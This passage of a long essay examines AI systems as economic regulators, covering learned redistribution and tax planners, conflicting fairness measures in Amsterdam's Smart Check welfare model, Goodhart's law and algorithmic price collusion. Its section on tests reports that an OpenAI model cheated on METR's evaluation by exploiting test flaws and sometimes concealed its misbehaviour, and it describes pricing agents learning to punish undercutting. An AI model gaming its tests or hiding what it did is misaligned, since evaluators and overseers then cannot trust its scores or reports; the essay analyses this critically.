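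Finally, the team compared the software with human referees. They gave 61 former players about an hour of practice at dividing the fund and paid them 2 pounds for every vote they won. In games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the learned rule won 62.4 percent of the votes of 244 new players. (The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, gives 63.3 percent.) The human referees gave too little weight to contributions, and in particular failed to reward poorer players who contributed a large share of the little they had.

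The human referees had only an hour of training, though, and were not legislators or economists. Koster and colleagues answer that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. That is true, but a fairer contest might have let the referees discuss the problem or study the records of earlier games. The players also did not know which referee was a program, and some might have voted differently if they had.

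### Later planners

The fund in that game started afresh every round, unlike a fishery or a forest. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a common pool that people can exhaust. The pool starts with 200 units. In each round, a mechanism hands some of them to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, so together they have to return about 71 percent of what they receive to keep the pool from shrinking. The game ends if the pool runs out.

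The team tested four mechanisms on 160 groups of four people, and each group played up to 40 rounds. When the mechanism gave everyone the same amount, only 5 percent of groups still had a pool at the end. When it gave players amounts proportional to what they had last returned, 60 percent of groups still had a pool, but never with all four players still taking part. Players who returned little received little, which left them little to return, and they eventually dropped out. An equal mixture of the two mechanisms kept the pool going in 30 percent of groups, and all four players were still active in each of those groups.

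The fourth mechanism was a planner trained to maximise the total amount players kept. Under it, 65 percent of groups lasted to the end, and just over half of those still had all four players. Players kept about 150 percent more than under the best of the other mechanisms, and their shares were more equal than under proportional payment, although the planner was not trained to aim for equality. It gave out less when the pool was low. It also cut off players who returned too little, but only for a few rounds.

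The researchers then studied what the planner did and wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. The simpler rule sustained the pool equally well, and more players liked it. This may be the most useful result in this line of research, because if people can turn the planner's behaviour into a rule they can explain, they can adopt the rule and switch off the software. The result also fits Gasztowtt and colleagues' finding that the tax planner did not need to monitor the economy.

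Other researchers have tried to rely less on human guesses in training. Tacchetti and colleagues' method starts with a random way of dividing the investment fund. People play under two versions of it and vote, virtual players learn to imitate them, and a new planner learns to please the virtual players. After about seven cycles, the resulting planner was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. In another experiment, simulated players learned quickly under each proposed rule, while the planner learned slowly across many groups of them. The resulting rule also worked with new human participants.

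Language models, the software behind chatbots, can also act as the planner. Gasztowtt and colleagues gave one a description of a simulated economy and a list of the policies it had already tried, with their scores, and asked it to propose the next one. The simulated players then learned to act under that policy, and the researchers added the result to the list. In three simulated settings, this method found good policies after far fewer trials than five others, including the AI Economist. The researchers used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models that are now well out of date, so current models might do better. However, simple trial and error also matched or beat the AI Economist in two of the three settings, so beating the AI Economist is not a demanding test.

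*TaxAgent* (2025) reports that taxes designed by a language model gave a better social outcome than Saez's formula and two other systems, again in simulation. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models also play the workers. Each worker has an invented life story and decides how much to work based on it. The workers periodically vote on which of several planners should set the taxes, and this voting made long-run results more stable. But a language model playing a plumber may not respond to a tax as a plumber would, and neither simulation shows how people would behave.

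### What carries over to an economy

These experiments give some support to letting software write rules, whereas the arguments from speed, consistency and bribery gave hardly any. In the investment game, software found a rule that most voters preferred to each of the three standard ones, and the rule did not belong to any single school of political philosophy. The common-pool planner also made people better off. In both experiments, people played for real money.

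But the method depends on repeating the game. The designers of the investment game could collect thousands of records, build virtual players from them, and check the virtual players against new people. A country has only one economy and a few past tax systems to learn from. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the paradox that designers need a good model of how people behave to find a good mechanism, but need the mechanism to learn how people behave under it. Models that imitate past behaviour also tend to miss sudden shifts, such as when enough people own a telephone that everyone else wants one. The seven-cycle method gets around this by using volunteers. If a government used it and each cycle took a tax year, citizens would live under trial systems for seven years before getting one that worked.

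People in an economy also have more time and better reasons to look for loopholes. Participants in the investment game had under half an hour, and the software had exact data on how many coins each of them held. If the rich player in the worked example could hide five of her ten coins, she would appear to have given everything, and would receive 6.8 coins instead of 3.9 under payment relative to means. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that these learned mechanisms are not guaranteed to withstand such players. They add that people who know the software is learning from them may change their behaviour to influence it.

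The computer also picked the rich player at random, so she had neither earned nor inherited her 10 coins. People who believe they earned their money may be less willing to accept a rule that takes it away, and their neighbours may be less willing to vote for one. The vote shares are therefore weak evidence of how an electorate would divide over a real tax.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often manage fisheries and pastures themselves, by talking, agreeing on limits and punishing those who break them. Koster and colleagues also left these options out of the common-pool game, to see what a planner could achieve alone. The software therefore beat other ways of planning from above, but the experiment does not show that it would beat a group whose members can talk to each other and set their own rules. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning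 in network common-pool resource games* (2026) takes up a related gap, which is that people mostly exchange things with their neighbours rather than through one central pool. It says that whether a learned mechanism can sustain cooperation in that setting is still an open question.

The participants had also read the instructions and consented, and they could leave, whereas a taxpayer can't withdraw from a tax experiment. A bad rule cost them a few pounds at most. Temporary exclusion worked well in the common-pool game, where it meant a few rounds without coins, but a family that loses a benefit for a month may not be able to pay the rent.

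The gap is narrower for the camera marketplace. The company has the order records and could compare different commissions on random groups of sellers, so it could probably train a planner much as these researchers did. But its sellers have not volunteered for an experiment, some of them live on their earnings there, and the company would probably train the planner to increase its own profit rather than to win their votes.

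Koster and colleagues write that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'", in which software makes policy without human intervention. They see their method as a way to develop policies, and would leave it to elected representatives to put them into effect. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include members of both the tax and the investment teams, wrote in 2025 that the field was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

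## Who decides what the machine should aim for?

Zheng and colleagues chose equality times productivity as their planner's aim, and Koster and colleagues chose votes. One of the main objections to machine regulators is about such choices. Every regulator of this kind needs an objective function, every objective function ranks some people's interests above others', and no technical fact settles which ranking is right. So whoever writes the function makes a political choice, even an engineer who thinks she is only setting up a calculation.

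### Three rules for three sellers

Suppose Kim, Lena and Omar sell cameras on the marketplace, and the company must choose one of three commission rules. It knows exactly how much each seller would earn a year under each rule, in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | Kim | Lena | Omar | Total | Equality | Equality × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 27 | 57 | 0.74 | 42 |
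| C | 13 | 13 | 13 | 39 | 1.00 | 39 |

Rule A produces the largest total. Rule B scores highest on the measure that Zheng and colleagues used. Rule C does the most for the poorest seller, a standard that economists name after the philosopher John Rawls. Software could find any of the three, depending on the objective it is given.

Equality here is 1 − Gini × N/(N−1), where N is the number of people and Gini is the Gini index, a measure of inequality. The Gini index is the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people, divided by N times the total income. Under rule B the gaps are 6, 9 and 15, which add up to 30, so the Gini index is 30/(3 × 57), or about 0.175. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 0.263, so equality is 0.737, and equality times the total income of 57 is 42. Under rule A the gaps add up to 60, so the Gini index is 60/(3 × 60), or one third, and equality is one half. Rule C has no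 gaps, so its equality is 1.

For three people, equality times total always equals twice the lowest income plus the middle one. Under rule B, that is 24 plus 18. Omar's income has no effect, because an extra dollar for the richest person raises the total but lowers equality by just enough to cancel the gain. With four people, as in the simulated tax economy, the weights on income from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. Letting the richest worker keep another coin therefore did not directly raise the planner's score. Keeping that worker building raised the score only because the tax on its income was shared with the other workers. People would disagree about whether that ranking is right, and few would guess it from the name "equality times productivity", which sounds like an even-handed compromise.

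### Testing the argument

Even learning software trained only for accuracy, such as a model that matches staff's past decisions on orders, has an aim that people set. The staff had some idea of what made an order suspicious, and the model learns it from their decisions. Training for accuracy also means treating a wrongful hold as exactly as bad as a missed fraud. So the first premise stands, although the people who set the aim may not have realised they were setting one.

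The second premise doesn't apply to every choice between rules. A rule that left the three sellers with 9, 9 and 39 would make all of them worse off than rule A, so it would score lower on any sensible objective. Nobody has to rank Kim against Omar to reject it, and searching for such bad rules is useful, uncontroversial work for software. But every switch between A, B and C makes at least one seller worse off, so choosing between them does require ranking the sellers.

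Facts can settle many disagreements. Two politicians who disagree over a tax may want the same outcome and differ only on how much less people would work. In the example, though, the company already knows every income, and Kim and Omar still disagree. Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, in which case one ranking may be correct, but the engineer can't use training to discover which one. Zheng and colleagues write that the weights in such a formula "encode a social choice".

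Choosing the aim is political because it binds people who disagree with it. Setting it therefore isn't a technical job, and the sellers have a reason to ask who did it. A parliament also binds people who disagree when it sets a tax, so this is not a reason to rule out regulation by software. On the marketplace, the owner sets the aim and may prefer a rule that is not in the table.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

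There are several ways to measure whether software treats groups of people fairly, and they often can't all be satisfied at once. Letting the owner choose any aim as long as the software is fair therefore leaves open which measure of fairness it must meet.

Suppose the marketplace has 200 sellers in the north, 100 of whom have broken a rule, and 200 in the south, 40 of whom have. In each region, the software catches 80 percent of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 20 percent of the honest sellers. It therefore flags 80 rule-breakers and 20 honest sellers in the north, and 32 of each in the south. A flag is wrong 20 percent of the time in the north and 50 percent in the south, even though the software looks fair because it has the same error rates in both regions. An employee who treats all flags alike will be much too hard on southern sellers.

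Engineers could fix this by cutting the number of wrongly flagged southern sellers to 8. A flag would then be equally reliable in both regions, but an honest northern seller would face a 20 percent risk of a wrongful flag, compared with 5 percent for an honest southern seller. Both measures could be equal across the regions only if the software caught far fewer northern rule-breakers. For example, if it flagged 20 of them and 5 honest northern sellers, it would miss 80 rule-breakers in the north and only 8 in the south.

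Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate. Alexandra Chouldechova published a related result in 2017. It follows from an equation that holds for every group:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If the software catches 80% of rule-breakers in both regions, and 80% of its flags are right in each, it wrongly flags 20% of honest people in the north, where half the people broke the rule, and 5% in the south, where a fifth did. When two groups break the rule at different rates, but the software catches the same share of rule-breakers in each and its flags are right equally often, the share of honest people wrongly flagged has to differ. Somebody must therefore decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

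### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam had to make this decision for its welfare system. It began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. In 2025, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the Pulitzer Center published *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*. Both accounts drew on the city's code and results.

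Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Officials would still make every final decision.

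The city's engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The engineers chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. Lighthouse Reports used four measures to compare how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
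|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the percentage of all applicants who were wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against using the percentage of flags that were wrong, because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

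The reason is humane, but the measure has a drawback that is easy to miss. The figures imply that about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with only about 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had reached its goal by cutting the non-Dutch figure in the third row to 13.7 percent, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, against 26 percent for a Dutch applicant in the same position. The difference between 53 and 40 percent may come partly from investigators' prejudice, since the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

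To reduce the bias, the engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating, and less to non-Western applicants judged the same way. They did the reverse for applicants with nothing to investigate. The gap on the city's measure nearly disappeared, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

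Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another. That goes further than the proofs, which show only that the measures can't all be equal at once. A poor model can sometimes improve on several of them together. The Amsterdam figures do show the conflict in practice, in a city that was trying hard to avoid bias.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was about as good at finding applications worth investigating. The bias also reversed: the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and with so few applications in each group, some of it may be chance. Lighthouse Reports also depended on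 the city to run its tests on the confidential data, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project manager had wanted another year or so of testing but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a consultancy. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the project in autumn 2024.

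Caseworkers then went back to screening applications by hand, although the city's own analysis had found that they too were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to a biased process is also a decision. He has a point, because stopping the pilot didn't make the system fair. But this is a weak argument for the model, which in the pilot was no better than the caseworkers at the job it was built for.

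Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, objected to the aim itself. He asked why the city didn't build software to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could use similar data and the same kind of training, and its mistakes would do people far less harm. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, similarly thinks it might be better to prevent fraud than to detect it, and that adding some optimisation afterwards doesn't address the deeper causes of discrimination. Amsterdam's engineers spent years comparing measures of fairness, but none of those measures tested whether the software should be looking for people who might be claiming too much.

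### Value laundering

Value laundering means passing off a contestable value choice as a neutral technical result, much as money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look like ordinary income. Suppose the marketplace's owner favours Omar, perhaps because large sellers attract buyers. He has the software maximise total income, gets rule A, and announces that an advanced model has found the best commission. An expert hired by Kim to check the calculation would find nothing wrong with it, but Kim's complaint is that the owner defined "best" as the highest total income.

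Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future, larger version of the AI Economist to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI system's results. They also warn that a model could give biased advice if its data leave out some communities or parts of the workforce. Their remedies include publishing the code and a statement of the ethical considerations behind each trained model. But they say that nobody could use their present simulation to reshape a real tax.

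A detail that looks purely mathematical can also involve a value choice. Without the factor N/(N−1), the equality formula becomes 1 minus the Gini index, and rule A scores 40, rule B 47 and rule C 39. If the company were choosing only between A and C, it would choose C under the original formula and A under the shorter one. Dropping the correction factor would therefore raise Omar's income from 13 to 40, and few sellers would think to ask about it.

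This can happen without anyone intending it. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, reports that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The claim rests on an analysis from before the pilot, and the entry does not name the measure of equality used. The entry, last edited in September 2025, marks the software as out of use but still makes the claim. The officials probably believed the claim when they wrote it, but a resident reading the entry would have seen the model described as fair without learning that the city had chosen what "fair" meant.

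Governments could pass off value judgments as expert findings long before they had learning software. A minister can commission an economic study with convenient assumptions and then claim to be following the experts. Learning software makes this easier to do because fewer people feel able to question the result, but it may also make it easier to detect, since engineers have to write the objective down.

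### Can people inspect a written aim?

Defenders of machine regulators stress that last point. A legislator may vote for a tax out of principle, to please a donor, or because her party told her to, and she may not know which reason mattered most. Coglianese and Lehr point out that an objective function, by contrast, has to be explicit, and that officials can disclose it.

Human agencies are hard to inspect. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could reveal the assumptions and trade-offs buried in such records. He would also require a file for every AI system used in an official decision, stating its purpose and how the agency evaluates and monitors it.

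Writing the aim down would help Kim. If she knew that the company was maximising total income, she could argue for a different aim, which she could not do if an employee had set the commission by instinct. But precision also makes political agreement harder. Legislators who disagree can often agree on a law that requires "reasonable" fees and leave courts to decide what that means in each case. They might never agree on how many dollars of Omar's income are worth one of Kim's, and whoever has to put a number in the formula may then choose it without them.

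People can also learn little from a published objective about how the learned policy treats each group. Rule B scores 42 with incomes of 12 for Kim and 27 for Omar, and it would still score 42 if the two swapped incomes. The score depends on how unequal the incomes are, not on who gets which. Software could put every immigrant seller at the bottom and every native-born seller at the top without changing the score.

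Smart Check is strong evidence for this because the city was unusually open. It disclosed several versions of the model and the 15 facts the model used, which did not include gender or nationality. The bias still appeared only when people compared the model's flags with investigators' findings for each group. The city had not compared applicants with and without children, and Lighthouse Reports found the extra risk to parents in its own analysis.

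Checking a model for bias against every group is hard because the groups quickly become small. De Zwart warned the city that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, and perhaps even more unfair to those in certain postal codes. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, which would leave an average of about 50 of the pilot's applicants in each. Only some of those 50 would be flagged, and even fewer flagged wrongly, so a serious bias could easily be mistaken for chance.

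### Aims chosen by vote

If the aim is a political choice, one answer is to make it the way democracies make others. Koster and colleagues present training on votes partly as a way to avoid having AI researchers choose the objective. They note that researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of everyone else.

Voting can work quite well for the three sellers, depending on the procedure. If each votes for the rule that pays them most, A, B and C get one vote each. If they vote on two rules at a time, B wins, because Kim and Lena prefer it to A, and Lena and Omar prefer it to C.

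Another rule, D, pays Kim nothing and Lena and Omar 29 each. Lena and Omar both earn more under D than under B, so D beats B by two votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority in this way, which they call the "tyranny of the majority". They think the danger was smaller in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumbered the rich one.

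Rule D causes another problem, a voting cycle. Kim and Omar both prefer A to D, so A beats D, but D beats B and B beats A. Whichever rule the company adopts, two of the sellers would vote to replace it with another. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Koster and colleagues looked for such cycles among the rules they compared in simulation and found none, but those rules came from a limited family.

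Although the players voted, the researchers also kept considerable influence over the aim. They selected the rival rules, which they describe as one way to keep people in control. They, not the players, also decided that each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds would equal its share of the vote. This gave minorities some protection, since a lone dissenter in a group of four had a one in four chance of getting her way.

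After the vote, the team asked players which rule was fairer, which was better for everyone, and which was better for them personally. Their answers about personal gain were by far the best predictor of their votes, although they did not account for every vote. A planner trained on votes like these will mostly learn what benefits the majority. That may be acceptable for sharing coins in a game, but such votes are a poor way to find out what people think is fair to others.

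Welfare is a harder case than the game because the people affected are a small minority. About 35,000 of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents received welfare at the end of 2024. In a citywide vote on Smart Check's aim, most voters would have been people the model would never score. They might also have misjudged what recipients wanted. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which people who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers rewarded them for a realistic answer.

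Koster and colleagues suggest adding constraints that protect particular groups, much as laws protect minorities. For the three sellers, requiring each to earn at least 10 would rule out D and make B the winner. A minimum of 13 would leave only C, so the person who sets the minimum can decide the outcome before anyone votes. Constitutions raise the same problem, which societies handle by making the basic protections hard to change and by arguing about them in public. A company or a welfare office can do something similar, but only if people know the constraint exists and who set it.

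Another option is a citizens' panel, a small group of people who hear evidence on a question and discuss it before giving a view. Unlike a referendum, a panel can give extra places to the people most affected. Amsterdam already had a body of this kind, the Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates. Officials presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021. In response to its objections, they used fewer facts about each applicant and dropped age. The city went ahead with the experiment even though the Participation Council asked it in March 2022 to stop, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that the model was out of proportion to the problem.

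The manager of the pilot doubted that the council would ever have approved the model, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He may have been right about their feelings, and being affected did not entitle them to the final say, since other residents pay for welfare and have an interest in how the city spends the money. But the people who would live under the model could change its details without being able to reject its aim. The elected city council did not vote on the model either, and heard about it after four years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, one of its members, learned of the project in March 2023, the month planned for the pilot's launch, and felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them.

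## Would the machine do what it was meant to do?

Even if Kim, Lena, Omar and the marketplace's owner all agreed on what commissions should achieve, the software could do something else, because engineers have to turn the aim into a score, and training then reinforces whatever raises the score. This is the safety objection to machine regulators, and it applies even when nobody has chosen a selfish or unfair aim.

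### Wiener's bottle factory and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for 200 pounds. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and the company is sending him 200 pounds.

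Wiener's warning applies when people describe the purpose to the machine incompletely and the machine acts so quickly or irrevocably that they can't step in. He wrote that they had then better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The factory owner would lose much less if he could stop production at the first unsold crate.

But Wiener doubted that people could count on being able to step in. Checkers programs of the time could adjust their own strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmers had chosen which factors a program considered, but they didn't foresee how it would play. Wiener thought people might understand a machine's methods only long after it had finished its task.

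Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had written such a program himself, and a photograph in Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) shows him playing against it in 1959. He answered Wiener in the same journal, Science, in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out that people haven't put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules he specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

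Samuel was right that the machine has no will of its own, but the bottle factory can make too many bottles without one. Overproduction is a subsidiary intention in his sense, because it follows from the instruction to maximise productivity. Samuel and Wiener's real disagreement was about whether people who know what they put into a machine can foresee what will come out. A checkers program that beats its own programmer supports Wiener's view that they can't. Samuel could fairly point out in 1981 that computers had done far more good than harm, but few computers had regulated people by rules learned by the machines themselves.

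### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The marketplace wants buyers to get what they paid for but can't observe that directly, so it trains its software to reduce recorded complaints. It also lets the software redesign the complaints procedure.

Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 orders each month go wrong and 80 percent of those buyers complain, which makes 240 complaints. The software could suspend the worst sellers, cutting bad orders to 250 and complaints to 200. It could instead add three pages to the complaint form, so that only 40 percent of disappointed buyers finish it. Even if careless sellers take advantage and bad orders rise to 350, the company records only 140 complaints. Training therefore favours the longer form, because complaints fall by 42 percent even though 50 more buyers a month receive a broken camera or none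 at all.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in 1975, in what he meant as a humorous aside at a conference in Sydney. Goodhart's law, in the wording that Goodhart (2006) applied to the European Central Bank, holds that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The 1975 remark was about central banks, which had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved with the rest of the economy and tried to control the economy by setting targets for those measures. The old relationships then broke down.

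A 1985 study by Andersen supports him. According to *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, Andersen compared several measures of money across developed economies. In each country, the measure the authorities had targeted had a different relationship to the economy from the untargeted ones. This is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, because a general shock such as a rise in oil prices could have disturbed the untargeted measures too.

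A proxy can also mislead when nobody reacts to it. If the company tries 1,000 versions of its rules for a week each and adopts the one with the fewest complaints, that version probably had a lucky week, and complaints will rise afterwards. The more versions the company tries, the more luck contributes to the best result.

Still, pursuing a proxy often helps. If the software could only suspend sellers and couldn't change the form, complaints would fall mostly because bad orders did. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe recent attempts to work out mathematically when pursuing a proxy serves the real goal and when it does harm. In the marketplace, much depends on how much power the company delegates, because software that writes rules has more ways to raise its score without improving anything than software that only applies them.

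### Programs that exploit their tests

Current AI systems exploit the way people score them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

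| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It had detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It also said that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published account, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

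The result shows that a high score can stop being informative even when specialists design the test and look for cheating. A marketplace owner with much less expertise has a similar problem when interpreting a fall in complaints. But solving programming tasks is very different from regulating a market, and the result doesn't show how often a machine regulator would exploit its score.

METR also saw cases, or heard of them from OpenAI, in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that people had noticed, but warned that if later models seem to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. A regulating program's clean record would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks.

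### When people adapt to the rule

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for predicting the effects of new policies from statistics gathered under old ones. A new policy changes what people expect and therefore how they behave, so the old statistics may no longer apply. This problem, known as the Lucas critique, can arise even if nobody cheats. Suppose sellers who ship late cause more disputes, and the software therefore holds their payments for ten days. Some of them need the money for postage, so they ship even later and disputes increase.

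Other people adapt on purpose. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues analysed this as "strategic classification", a game in which a rule-maker announces a rule and people then pay to change how they appear under it. Suppose the marketplace's old data show that fraudsters almost never have 20 past sales, so the software releases payments immediately to anyone who does. A fraudster can fake 20 sales at 4 dollars each, which costs him 80 dollars. He expects to steal 100 dollars before the company closes his account, so he expects a profit of 20 dollars.

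The company could raise the threshold to 26 sales, which would cost him 104 dollars to fake. That would stop him, but honest sellers with 20 to 25 sales would have to wait for their money. If somebody found a way to fake a sale for 2 dollars, the company would need a threshold of 51.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study the same problem in models that engineers train on unmanipulated data but then apply to data that people have manipulated. They propose working out how people would manipulate their data under each candidate rule, then judging the rule on the manipulated data. They show that this makes predictions manipulation-proof if the rule-maker knows what manipulation costs. The marketplace could perhaps estimate the cost of a fake sale, but it would have a harder time estimating the cost of a trick that nobody has used yet.

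These problems have a common mathematical form. Let θ be a rule, and let D(θ) be the data that people produce while they live under it. Let L(θ, D) be the average cost of the mistakes that rule θ makes on data D. If θ₀ is the old rule, ordinary training chooses

θ₁ = the θ that minimises L(θ, D(θ₀)).

But once θ₁ takes effect, people respond to it, and the loss becomes L(θ₁, D(θ₁)). The company wants the rule that minimises L(θ, D(θ)), where θ determines both the decisions and the data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem "performative prediction" in 2020. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, describes it as a feedback loop in which a predictor influences the system it learns from.

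The simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to avoid tax by alternating high and low incomes. The planner taxed each period separately, and its top rates were low enough that a high income in one period could be taxed less than the same amount spread over two. Suppose the tax is 60 percent on the first 100 coins in each period and 20 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 120 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays 80. Zheng and colleagues saw workers do this under both the planner's taxes and Saez's formula, though nobody had programmed them to avoid tax.

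The planner kept its lead despite the avoidance because it had trained alongside workers who were adapting to it. But such training protects only against responses that the simulation contains. The simulated workers couldn't hide income or move abroad, and they hadn't learned to block one another, as human players later did.

Learning may not help at all without some assumption about how people respond. Helou reports a result about a rule-setter's regret, which is the total it has lost compared with using the best rule from the start. If people can respond in any way, regret grows in proportion to time, so the average loss per round doesn't shrink. If their responses are reasonably predictable, the average loss can shrink towards zero. Whether learning helps therefore depends largely on whether real people are predictable enough, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

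### Pricing programs that keep prices high

The marketplace might leave prices alone and expect competition to keep them down, but this can fail if the sellers also use learning software. Novikov (2026) observes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that since 2023 learning systems have become both designers of economic rules and participants under them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested the danger in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms sold competing products that each cost 1 to make, and could choose among 15 prices. Each firm set its price with a program that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous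 period. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time passed. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while a single firm that owned both products would have charged about 1.92. The researchers measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. If a firm would earn 100,000 dollars under competition and 150,000 under monopoly, a gain of 80 percent means it earns 140,000. In most of their experiments the gain was between 70 and 90 percent. It was smaller with more firms, but still 56 percent with four.

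The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels discourage it among their members.

Later research both supports and qualifies these results. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In markets with just two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing programs based on language models also set prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high those prices were.

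On the other side, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the Q-learning programs worked and saw no immediate reason for alarm. One difficulty is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price change a minute, 500,000 periods would take almost a year, during which costs and customers would change. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that the outcome also depends on the program's design. Prices came much closer to the competitive level when a program also learned from what it would have earned at prices it hadn't charged.

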